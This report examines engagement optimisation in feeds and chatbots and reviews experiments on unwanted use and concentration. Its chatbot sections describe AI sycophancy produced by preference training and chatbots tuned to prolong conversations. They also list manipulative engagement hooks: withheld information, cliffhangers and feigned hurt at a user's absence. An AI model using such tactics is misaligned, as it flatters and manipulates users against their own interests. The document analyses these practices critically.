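# Limits on engagement optimisation in AI systems to protect users' attention

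## How engagement optimisation works and why attention might need protection

In the technology industry, engagement means measurable use of a product, such as minutes watched, clicks, replies, messages sent and return visits. Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a system to increase engagement. Video services and social networks have done this for more than a decade with recommender systems, which predict how a user will respond to each available item and choose what to show next. Some chatbot developers now do it too, on purpose or as a by-product of how they train and test their models. Critics argue that the practice takes control of attention away from users, while defenders answer that people come back to what they find useful.

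Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from studies of hours spent, mood or depression, which often stand in for studies of attention. All four can vary independently. A person may spend three hours a day on a video app, feel cheerful and concentrate well, while someone who quits the app may concentrate better without feeling any happier.

### How software ranks a feed

Most large platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. X, formerly Twitter, published a description of the ranking steps with the code for its "For You" feed (X, 2026).

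When a user opens the feed, the software loads that user's history: what they liked, replied to and shared, and whom they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two pools. One holds recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other covers the whole network, and there a model looks for posts that match the user's past engagement. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability of fifteen different responses, among them a like, a reply, a click, a video view and "dwell", which means lingering on the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

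score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The system raises a post's score for predicted likes and shares and lowers it for predicted blocks, mutes and reports. It then reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author and shows the user the highest-scoring posts. The system adds what the user does next to the history it uses for the next round of predictions, and this also becomes new training data.

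The recommender system maximises this weighted sum, which is called the ranking objective. None of the fifteen responses in the sum measures whether users regret the time they spent. If someone scrolls for two hours and later wishes they had stopped after twenty minutes, the system has still received two hours of positive signals, unless they pressed "not interested" while scrolling.

The choice of objective can change which video a recommender favours. Suppose video A holds viewers for 4 minutes on average and 20% of them call it worthwhile in a survey, while video B holds them for 2 minutes and 70% call it worthwhile. A recommender would favour A if it optimised for viewing time and B if it optimised for survey responses.

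| | Minutes watched | Share calling it worthwhile | Score by minutes | Score by minutes + 6 × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 4 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Video B | 2 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 6.2 |

Ranked by minutes watched, video A beats video B by 4 to 2. If the score also includes six times the share of viewers who called the video worthwhile (20% for A and 70% for B), B wins by 6.2 to 5.2. The weight on that share determines how many minutes of viewing approval counts for. At a weight of 4 the videos tie at 4.8, and at any lower weight A ranks first. A company that sets the weight at 3 can therefore truthfully advertise a feed that takes account of user surveys, even though it still ranks A above B.

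Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. Only a small sample of users sees a survey, so the platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. Staff of one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2. In practice, the worthwhile share in the table would therefore be much noisier than the minutes.

Platforms use engagement for more than ranking. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ranking formula from the metrics used to decide whether a new feature launches after a week or two of testing, from team goals over six to twelve months, and from company-wide targets such as daily active users. A platform could add survey answers to its ranking formula and still choose which features to launch based on clicks.

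Engagement optimisation increases use. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. We can't tell from these figures whether those users missed the time or were glad to spend less.

### How a chatbot comes under the same pressure

Developers can push a chatbot towards engagement, sometimes unintentionally, even though it has no feed to rank. In the usual training method, human raters compare candidate answers, and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they prefer. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this rewards whatever pleases at the end of a single turn, while the training signal never includes regret or progress weeks later. One predictable result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user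 at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

Product testing adds to the pressure to increase engagement. Companies give a new version to some of their users and compare the results with the old one. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company also needs ever more people to use and pay for its product, and Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued conversation even when less would be better for the user.

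Other developers have aimed at engagement directly. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's researchers trained a second model to score a chatbot's draft replies, based on what users had done after earlier replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Conversations grew up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

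Meta has since gone further. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of character chatbots, offered on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Trained annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, and these rankings supplied the main reward. Another model estimated the probability that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and engineers used this estimate to help select training examples. In week-long tests, seven of eight newly released versions beat the baseline, the strongest by 8.8% on Meta's measure of engagement breadth and 19.4% on its measure of depth. Like the figures from Chai, these measure use. They show that developers can train a chatbot to keep people talking longer, which is a precondition of harm to attention but far from proof of it.

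### What attention is, and three ways to harm it

Psychologists use the word "attention" for several related abilities. Selective attention is the ability to focus on one source of information among several, such as one voice in a noisy room. Sustained attention is the ability to keep that focus over time, as in an hour of reading. Executive control is the ability to keep behaviour in line with a goal despite distractions. It helps readers resist the urge to check their phones, and return to reading if they do check them.

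These abilities draw on the same limited resource, and some distractibility is normal. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from a series by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a brain that evolved to break off what it is doing when something new, rewarding or socially relevant appears. Too much unbroken focus can be as maladaptive as too little, so a sensible policy cannot aim to remove all interruptions. The worry is about products that supply novelty and social signals continuously, at moments the user did not choose.

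Attentional harm covers three different things:

- A weaker ability to concentrate. The person does worse at demanding tasks even when the phone is in another room.
- Unwanted use, meaning time on a product that the person would cut if their choices matched their own considered wishes. Their concentration may be entirely intact.
- Interruption. A notification arrives in the middle of a task and performance drops, perhaps only for a minute. Experiments that CFG cites found such effects even from brief notifications.

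Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A concentration test cannot show whether someone watches more than they want to. A fall in viewing time means less unwanted use only if the viewer wanted to cut those minutes.

### Grounds for protecting attention

In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar credit the economist Herbert Simon with the 1971 observation that a wealth of information makes attention scarce. Scarcity explains why companies compete for attention and advertisers pay for it. It does not show that winning attention is wrong, since novelists and preachers compete for it too.

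James Williams, a philosopher who had worked at Google, added the moral argument that distraction threatens autonomy in his book *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018). Distraction gets in the way of what a person is doing now, and if it goes on long enough, it can also pull them away from their longer-term goals and weaken the reflection through which they settle on goals at all. Williams stressed that the contest is uneven, because one person's self-control is up against the kind of machine intelligence that beat the world champion at Go, used here to prolong the session. In *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist*, Aylsworth and Castro (2022) hold that autonomy includes at least the ability to set and pursue one's own ends, and argue that threats to it create duties to others as well as to oneself.

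Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, ask whether society should tolerate the attention economy. They describe it as two linked trades, in which users give their attention in return for a service and developers auction that attention to advertisers. They apply a test from the philosopher Debra Satz, who calls a market noxious when it is toxic to important human values. A market is noxious if it scores high enough on any one of four features: extreme harm to individuals, harm to society, participants whose capacity to choose is weak, and participants too vulnerable to refuse the deal. Castro and Pham find that the attention economy scores highly on all four.

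Their case is uneven. The section on individual harm relies mainly on the psychologist Jean Twenge's data on loneliness, depression and suicide risk among American teenagers. These data are largely correlational and concern mental health rather than attention. Only one of the studies they cite there deals with attention. In that trial, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported better concentration. Even CFG, which favours regulation, describes the average association between social media use and depressive symptoms in adolescents as small and variable, though it argues that averages hide serious harm to particular users.

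The argument about weakened choice bears more directly on attention. Castro and Pham take it from *Hooked*, a popular manual for app developers by Nir Eyal. The manual teaches a four-step cycle: a trigger such as a notification brings the user to the app; the user does something easy in the hope of a reward; the reward varies unpredictably, as on a slot machine; and the user then invests something, perhaps a new photo, which makes another round more likely. A manual is better evidence of what designers intend than of what users experience. Still, this one describes how to get people to use an app without deliberating, which is the core of the complaint. On vulnerability, Castro and Pham observe that teenagers make plans and adults do business on these platforms, so people who stay away lose out socially or professionally.

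Other writers argue for a right to attention. The legal scholar Jasper Tran derived one from American law in 2015, and Anuj Puri has since defended a narrower right to "attentional privacy" against intrusive and addictive technologies. A more general argument starts from people's right against significant interference with their bodies without consent. The reasons usually given for that right, such as self-ownership and autonomy, apply equally to the mind, and attention is so central to perceiving, remembering and acting that protecting the mind requires protecting attention. Under the resulting right, people are free to direct their attention as they like, and others have a duty not to disrupt it. Fortney (2025), in *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, draws on Buddhist texts to argue that people have more than the right to direct their attention.

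Such a right has limits. An ambulance may use its siren, and people can waive the right, as an athlete does by agreeing to play in front of a hostile crowd. The main question is whether users of a feed waived it by signing up. They seem to have done so if they could easily have refused, but the waiver counts for much less if Castro and Pham are correct about what users lose by refusing.

A further proposal, from CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems*, would change what regulators have to prove. The paper defends "cognitive integrity", the capacity to attend, decide and think critically in line with one's own goals. It argues that harm to this capacity comes before any diagnosis, so regulators should ask whether a specific feature acts on a known pathway of risk, and should not have to show that a platform caused someone's illness. The proposal rests on rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights,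 including mental integrity and freedom of thought, although the Charter does not directly bind private companies as ordinary legislation does. The lower burden of proof suits gradual harms, but it could also condemn a feature that acts on a real pathway with only a trivial effect, which is a reason to require measured effect sizes.

### The case against limits

The main objection is that engagement usually reflects value. Billions of people return to these services by choice. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". The economist William Rinehart estimated in 2021 that an average consumer values a year of Facebook at more than $4,500, many times what the company earns from that person. Self-interest can also restrain platforms. Cunningham and colleagues recount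 that when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above a comparison group's.

This is a serious argument about services as a whole, but it is weaker for individual sessions, because someone can value Facebook at thousands of dollars a year and still wish they had closed it earlier one evening. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts they thought an ideal feed should prioritise. Some researchers model this gap as a conflict between a person's impulsive and considered preferences.

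The other objection is that limits on adults are paternalistic, and some critics of the industry share it. Castro and Pham reject restrictions on screen time as such and prefer warning labels, like those on American cigarette packets, because labels strengthen a person's agency. Anderson and colleagues want chatbot providers to offer an opt-in mode that serves users' long-term well-being and that users can overrule. The objection is weaker for children, since few people think a ten-year-old's choices determine what is good for that child.

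The charge of paternalism is stronger against some limits than others. A daily cap stops adults from doing something they may want to do. A rule about the ranking formula changes what comes up next, which the company was already choosing, but doesn't stop anyone from watching anything. Someone still has to choose the new formula, and surveys are a less neutral guide than they look. The workshop participants had seen answers shift with small changes of wording, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment with questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial demotion.

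### Five kinds of limit

An attentional limit is a rule meant to prevent attentional harm by restricting what a system may optimise for, show, say or switch on by default. Legislators, regulators, researchers and companies have proposed or tried five kinds.

Limits on the ranking objective change the score, as the survey term did for videos A and B. They address the source of unwanted use in a feed, but an outsider cannot check compliance from the screen alone. To do that, the outsider needs access to the company's code, weights and test results.

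Limits on interface features are easier to inspect. Autoplay and infinite scroll remove the points where people would naturally stop, and notifications interrupt whatever else they are doing. Laws and lawsuits often call such features "addictive design". The term means that the features encourage compulsive or excessive use and does not imply a medical diagnosis.

Time limits, such as daily caps or night-time curfews, are the simplest to state. They are also the least selective, because a cap restricts homework help as much as scrolling that users later regret.

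Limits on chatbots can cover what they say and remember, since there may be no feed or autoplay to regulate. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a method for evaluating chatbot behaviour, lists engagement hooks such as cliffhangers that hold back information the chatbot could give at once, loose ends that give users a reason to return, and expressions of hurt at the user's absence. A system that remembers details of a user's life can make such appeals personal. It will be hard to decide what to limit, because the list also includes telling users that the chatbot is always there for them, which a lonely person may want to hear.

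Limits on defaults leave every option available and change only the setting that applies when the user does nothing. This change can have a large effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a Massachusetts court case, 0.72% of users hid "like" counts when they had to switch the setting on themselves, while 35% left it on when hiding was the default.

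## Measuring unwanted use: the digital addiction experiment

To measure unwanted use, researchers have to compare what people do with what they would have chosen for themselves. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) made this comparison in a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults, and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of the time participants spent on social media.

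The three economists define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, without reference to any diagnosis. Habit formation means that using an app today increases the desire to use it later. A self-control problem means that people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit formation can be harmless on its own, since people also come to want more of something as they get better at it. Self-control problems lead to unwanted use if the choice made in advance is the considered one.

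### How the experiment worked

In March and April 2020, the researchers showed 3.3 million people advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that did not mention phone use. About 26,000 people clicked. After screening and a first survey, the researchers randomly assigned 2,126 of them to groups. The main analysis covers the 1,933 who stayed to the end.

All participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on screen. The researchers counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

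The researchers offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over a three-week period, and told them about the offer three weeks before it began. They also let 60% of participants set their own daily limit for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most participants could extend the limit only after a delay of up to 20 minutes, or not at all. The researchers assigned the two offers by separate random draws, so some participants received both.

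| Weeks | What happened in the payment group | Effect on daily use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Nothing yet | – |
| 4–6 | Participants knew the payment was coming | −5 minutes |
| 7–9 | Participants earned money for using less | −56 minutes |
| 10–12 | Payment had ended | −19 minutes |
| 13–15 | Payment had ended | −12 minutes |

The last two rows are the evidence for habit formation. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the payment group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than people who were never offered payment. If use depended only on the rewards and temptations of the moment, that gap would have closed when the payments ended.

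The limits test for self-control problems, because people who expect to stick to their plans have little reason to block their own phones. Participants earned nothing by setting a limit, but 89% of those with the option set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. Access to limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to forgo an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, although about four in ten would give up nothing for it.

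To test how well people foresee the problem, the researchers asked participants to predict their future use and offered a small reward for predictions within 15 minutes of their actual daily average. Participants with neither treatment used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. Allcott and colleagues calculate from this that people underestimate their temptation by about a quarter.

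People understood their habits well enough to predict correctly that the payment would keep reducing their use after it ended. But they barely cut down in the weeks before the payment started, although doing so would have made the paid weeks easier.

### From minutes to a share of use

If social media is habit-forming, the immediate effect of the limits understates the damage, because someone who gives in today will want the app more next month. Allcott and colleagues therefore built a model in which use depends on how much a person values the app, the habit left over from earlier use, and temptation, an extra pull that exists only at the moment of choice. They assumed that self-set limits remove temptation completely. In its simplest version, the model comes down to this:

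share of use due to self-control problems = (immediate effect of limits ÷ (1 − h)) ÷ starting use

Here h is the habit effect, meaning the extra daily minutes that each minute of daily use adds later on. The payment data supply its value. About 0.34 of the original cut carried over into the next three weeks (19 of 56 minutes). The model carries another 0.10 directly into the three weeks after that, and the remainder fades quickly, for a total of about 0.49. The formula divides by 1 − h because the extra minutes feed the habit in their turn. In their first three weeks the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, so:

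share = (24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49)) ÷ 153 ≈ 0.31

This is about 48 minutes a day, roughly twice the immediate effect of the limits. In their online appendix, Allcott and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 34 to 75 minutes, or 22% to 49% of starting use. Their estimates under other assumptions range from 43 to 127 minutes. The estimate was about 61 minutes when they inferred temptation from what people would give up to keep the limits, and 123 when they allowed for limits that remove only part of the temptation.

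The 16% reduction is a measured difference between randomly assigned groups, while the 31% also depends on the model's assumption about how habits build up. The model predicted that the effect of the limits would grow as old habits faded, but it fell to 19 minutes a day by the last week. Participants may have lost motivation, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16% figure is better supported, but about half of the time that the limits freed went to other apps on the same phone.

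Unwanted use also varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment by the same economists, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. The same daily cap for everyone would restrict many people who have almost no unwanted use.

Participants in the payment group reported better concentration and less distraction, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. These findings come from survey answers, and a test of concentration might give a different result.

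### Other ways to measure unwanted use

Questionnaires on problematic use are much cheaper than experiments. Respondents report symptoms such as losing sleep, feeling anxious without their phone, or trying and failing to cut down. This can identify people in serious difficulty, who would not show up in an average of minutes spent. But questionnaires can also count behaviour that people don't mind. Allcott and colleagues used a 16-question scale adapted from two older ones, and 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, yet 42% said they used their phone the right amount. The most common sign was checking the phone immediately on waking, which people who are happy with their phone use may also do.

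*Self-Control in Cyberspace*, a 2019 review, helps to explain the mismatch by distinguishing the everyday struggles of most users from those of a smaller group whose device use causes distress or disrupts their lives. Some researchers have long applied the word "addiction" to this smaller group, and scales that grew out of the study of addiction suit it better than they suit most users.

Regret ratings can identify the sessions that people wish they had skipped. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), participants rated their regret over social media sessions for seven days, and the researchers tried to predict regretted sessions from context and data from wearable sensors. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used an AI model to analyse 34,000 smartphone screenshots, which can connect regret to what was on the screen. Ratings can distinguish an hour someone spent messaging a friend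 from an hour of clips they regret watching. Unlike logs, though, ratings can be skewed by a bad mood or a missed deadline, which can make someone regret a session they had wanted, and asking people repeatedly about regret may change how they use their phones.

Logged screen time avoids errors of memory, but it does not show what people wanted. Phone Dashboard also could not record use on participants' tablets and computers, so the researchers had to rely on self-reports for those devices.

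Economists often ask instead how much a person would have to be paid to give up an app for a few weeks. That amount reflects everything the person gets from the app, including benefits that a regret rating might miss. But it is a poor measure of overuse, because people can overuse an app they value highly. It also depends on whether other people are using the app.

### Users who would prefer that the platform did not exist

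Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated the value of using a platform from the value of its existence. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. The students knew that their answers might determine a real offer, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The averages for current users appear in *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief on the study:

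| Condition | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Quit while everyone else stays | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quit while other participants at the university receive the same request | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

TikTok users who wanted $55 to quit on their own would, on average, have paid to quit as a group. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, though they would rather it did not exist. Users who wanted a platform gone but kept using it most often cited fear of missing out. The researchers also asked about Maps, an app with no social side, as a comparison, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without it.

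The share of users in the trap depends on the question asked. In the exercise with money at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. When the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The two sets of figures need not match, because a month's break for a circle of students is a much smaller change than a world without the platform. All the participants were college students, who are unusually exposed to what their classmates do online.

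The finding weakens the argument that a platform must benefit people if they demand a high price to give it up. Part of that price may be what they would pay to avoid being left out, and the same could apply to Rinehart's estimate of Facebook's value to consumers. But this trap differs from a self-control problem. A student who opens Instagram because all her friends are there may be spending the evening exactly as she planned. Setting limits for herself would not help, because she wants to avoid being the only one who leaves.

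### How far the estimate can be trusted

The participants in the digital addiction experiment were volunteers, and fewer than one in a thousand people who saw the advertisements ended up in the analysis. Two-thirds had a college degree, compared with 30% of American adults, and their average age was 34. When Allcott and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups, the estimate of unwanted use rose from 48 to 52 minutes a day. That adjustment covers income, education, sex, race and age, but it can't correct for other ways the volunteers may have been unusual, such as being more interested in self-improvement or more tolerant of tracking software.

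Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, used purchase records to avoid the problem. An American mobile platform sells a drama series in 80 one-minute episodes, which viewers unlock with tokens. Larger packages of tokens cost less per episode, so anyone who plans to watch a lot should buy a large one, but many viewers repeatedly bought small ones. Bao infers from these choices that paying viewers, who watched for 51 minutes on average, had intended to watch for 28.

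Bao found that viewers kept making repeat purchases of small packages however many episodes they had already seen. If they were buying small packages only to try the series, these purchases should have become rarer once they knew whether they liked it. Bao's method therefore supports the claim that people consume more than they plan to, in a setting with no recruitment and no experimenter. It does not reproduce the 31%, since viewers of one paid drama differ from users of six free apps.

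Paying participants to use less raises another difficulty, because it could suggest that the researchers disapproved of their habits, or it could replace their own reasons for cutting down. If it had badly damaged those reasons, their use should have risen above the comparison group's when the payments stopped, but it did not. It is less clear why the reduction lasted. Allcott and colleagues note that participants may have learned something about life with less social media, or let online contacts lapse, and their model counts both as "habit".

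The limits involved no payment, but the surveys guided participants through setting them and encouraged participants to match their stated ideal use. Before the experiment, only 5% of respondents used any app to limit their phone use. The economists expect that offering the feature without guidance would have had a smaller effect. A rule that only required platforms to include a time-limit tool in their settings would therefore probably reduce use by less than 16%.

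Treating the earlier choice as authoritative also involves a philosophical assumption. Someone who sets a 20-minute limit on Sunday can't know that a friend will post wedding photographs on Tuesday. A delay before the limit can be extended is a compromise that allows a change of mind but gives a passing impulse time to fade. *Digital addiction* reports that the economists randomly varied the length of this delay in the original experiment and are now analysing the results with two colleagues.

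The experiment did not change the apps, which is its largest gap for anyone who wants to regulate design. Ranking, autoplay and notifications were the same in every group, so the 31% cannot be divided among them. Some of it may have little to do with engagement optimisation. After Facebook, the largest reductions were in web browsers, which have no single feed to optimise. People also report eating too much unhealthy food and exercising too little, which can be explained without recommender systems.

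In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to tell an addictive feature from one that is merely engaging. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would want to do without the addictive one. To apply this test, researchers would have to vary a single feature and find out what users would have chosen beforehand.

In Bao's model of short-video viewing, temptation lasts less than five minutes on average, so a one-minute episode ends while the urge to continue is still strong. In simulations, seven-minute episodes removed about 18% of the loss that temptation causes viewers, and a two-minute advertising break before each token purchase removed about 25%. These results identify a plausible mechanism, but the study did not test a redesigned series on real viewers.

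The experiment's date also matters, because it took place in 2020, during the first months of the pandemic and before short videos had spread across the major platforms. All its participants were adults.

### First applications to chatbots

Researchers have begun to test whether AI chatbots are habit-forming, with mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot daily as an assigned task, while a control group played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued their task at some point, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This counts against the idea that any regular contact with a companion chatbot creates a habit. But each group had only 65 people at follow-up, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may respond differently from people assigned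 to use one.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) is closer to the payment experiment, because participants gave up AI for a period and the researchers then checked whether the effect lasted. Two weeks after the break, participants reported spending significantly less time with AI than the control group did. Usage records shared by 172 of the treated participants also showed a reduction, but it was not statistically significant. People who have just completed a break may overstate how much they have changed, so the evidence of habit formation is weaker than the self-reports suggest.

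Surveys cannot show whether people keep using chatbots out of habit or because they like them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and found that those with more intensive use at the start were more likely to still be using chatbots later. Either habit formation or a stable liking for the product would produce this pattern.

Questionnaires also have problems. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing measures of AI dependence with young adults' own judgements of whether they were dependent, and the two did not match. One reason may be that a single score combines different problems. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes escapist role-play, attachment to a simulated companion and compulsive information-seeking, and suggests that each may need a different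 remedy.

In the study of young adults, those who considered themselves dependent differed from the others in how often they used chatbots, but not significantly in how long their sessions lasted. A time limit that interrupts only long conversations could therefore miss someone who opens a chatbot for two minutes, forty times a day.

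## Testing concentration: the two-week mobile internet block

Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut down on social media, and those people said they could concentrate better, but the economists did not test this. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) cut off the internet on participants' phones for two weeks and tested their attention before and after. Scores improved slightly. This is rare experimental evidence on the ability to concentrate, rather than on unwanted use or interruption, but it doesn't show which part of the mobile internet was responsible.

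### How the trial worked

Castelo and colleagues recruited American and Canadian iPhone users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample was 467 people, with an average age of 32, who agreed to install Freedom, an app that blocks a phone's internet access over both Wi-Fi and mobile data. Participants could still make calls, send text messages, and go online on a laptop or tablet. The app recorded whether the block was on, and participants received the same payment whether or not they kept it on.

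The researchers randomly assigned 242 people to start the block straight away and 225 to wait two weeks. Everyone took the same surveys and attention test at the start, after two weeks and after four. The waiting group served as the comparison for the first two weeks. It then began its own block, and the first group could use mobile internet again.

This crossover design tests the effect twice and guards against practice effects. If people did better only because they had seen the test before, the waiting group would also have improved during its first two weeks.

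### How the attention test is scored

The test was a five-minute online version of the gradual onset continuous performance task, a standard measure of sustained attention. Pictures of cities and mountains fade into one another. Participants press the space bar for each city and do nothing for each mountain. Nine in ten pictures are cities, so pressing soon becomes automatic, and people whose minds wander tend to press for mountains too.

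The score, called d-prime, takes account of both missed cities and mistaken presses for mountains:

d′ = z(share of cities pressed) − z(share of mountains pressed)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 98% becomes about 2.05 and 25% becomes about −0.67. A participant who pressed for 98% of cities and 25% of mountains would score 2.05 + 0.67 = 2.72. Someone who pressed at random would score zero, because the two shares would be equal.

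In the group that started straight away, the average score rose from 2.75 to 2.91. The participant in the example could make a similar gain, to 2.89, by pressing for 20% of mountains instead of 25%. At the test's usual speed of one picture every 0.8 seconds, that means about two fewer mistakes in five minutes.

### What changed

The table shows the size of each improvement as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

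| Outcome | First group, during the block | Second group, while waiting | Second group, during the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention (test) | 0.24 | No significant change | 0.28 |
| Attention lapses (self-reported) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | No significant change | 0.52 |
| Subjective well-being | 0.46 | No significant change | 0.36 |

Castelo and colleagues equate the gain on the attention test with reversing ten years of age-related decline, or with about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The first comparison sounds dramatic mainly because scores on this test fall slowly with age. The test measures attention to a dull five-minute task, and nobody has shown that a gain of this size would be noticeable in an hour of reading.

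Mental health improved more than attention. The researchers describe the effect on depression symptoms as larger than that of antidepressants, but warn that their sample differs from those in clinical trials. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because antidepressant trials usually measure a drug's advantage over a placebo, while this trial had no placebo and its figure compares people before and after the block.

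Another headline figure is that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three main outcomes, but chance alone would also produce a high rate. If the outcomes were independent and each had an even chance of improving, 87.5% of participants would improve on at least one. The outcomes are related, so the rate expected from chance would be somewhat lower but still high. On the attention test, 59% of the first group improved during the block, compared with 46% of the waiting group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for an effect comes from the average scores, which followed significantly different patterns over time in the two groups.

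Among participants who supplied screenshots of their phone use at all three points, average screen time in the first group fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day, then rose to 265 after the block. Participants in both groups said they spent more of their time during the block on activities such as socialising in person, exercising, being outdoors, doing hobbies and reading books. They spent less time on news, television and YouTube, and slept about 17 minutes longer a night.

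These changes, together with stronger feelings of self-control and social connection, statistically accounted for much of the improvement in mood and mental health. None of them accounted for the improvement in sustained attention. Castelo and colleagues suggest that people with fewer distractions get more practice at focusing on one thing, but they did not test this.

It is unclear how long the gain in attention lasts. Two weeks after the first group got its mobile internet back, its average attention score was 2.85, between its starting score and its peak. The researchers report that well-being and mental health were still significantly above their starting levels at that point, but do not report the same for attention.

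### How much the block explains

Most participants did not keep to the block. Of the 467 who agreed to it, 266 set it up and only 119 kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The main analysis still includes people who ignored the block, because those who manage two weeks without mobile internet probably differ from those who give up, and dropping the second group would undo the random assignment. Including them normally makes an effect look smaller than it is for people who comply.

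Compliance with the block made little difference in this trial. The improvement in sustained attention, pooled across both groups, was 0.23 for everyone in the analysis and 0.26 for those who complied. If the block caused the gain, we might expect a larger gap between these figures. Castelo and colleagues infer that simply reducing mobile internet use may be enough. The figures could also be similar because the gain came partly from taking part in the study.

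Another difficulty is that many participants dropped out. The main attention result covers 244 people, just over half of those who signed up. Participants left the two groups at similar rates, which limits the bias in comparing them. But those who left had scored worse on the attention test at the start, so the result may not apply to the people with the most trouble concentrating.

Expectations may also have influenced the results. Participants knew the study was about how smartphones affect well-being, and 83% were motivated to use their phones less. The waiting group reported fewer attention lapses after two weeks with no change to their phones. Their improvement was about a quarter as large as the first group's, so at least some of the self-reported benefit probably did not come from the block.

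The attention test is harder to influence in this way, and the waiting group's scores on it did not rise. But that group knew its block had not started, while those who had just finished the two-week block may have expected to do well and tried harder. Researchers could rule this out by giving the comparison group another task that participants also believed would help them.

The block removed feeds along with everything else that needs a connection, including email, web browsing, online games and work chat. It also stopped most app notifications, so someone whose block was still running during the final test would have had fewer interruptions from the phone and might have scored better for that reason alone. A regulator deciding whether to restrict autoplay or personalised ranking can conclude only that constant mobile access as a whole may weaken concentration. Experiments that change a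 single feature provide more specific evidence.

The trial could also understate some harms. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that in most such experiments one person gives up social media while their friends keep using it. Critics of social media are mainly concerned about what happens when a whole generation adopts it. A student whose phone is offline still sits in a classroom full of people checking theirs, and a trial that changes one phone at a time cannot measure what would happen if everyone stopped.

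### Short videos and poor concentration

Nearly all other research on this question compares people who already use their phones differently. A link between short videos and poor concentration in these studies could come from reverse causation, where people who struggle to concentrate are drawn to the videos, or from confounding, where something else, such as stress or poor sleep, both weakens concentration and increases viewing. Random assignment in the phone trial deals with both problems, at least before people drop out.

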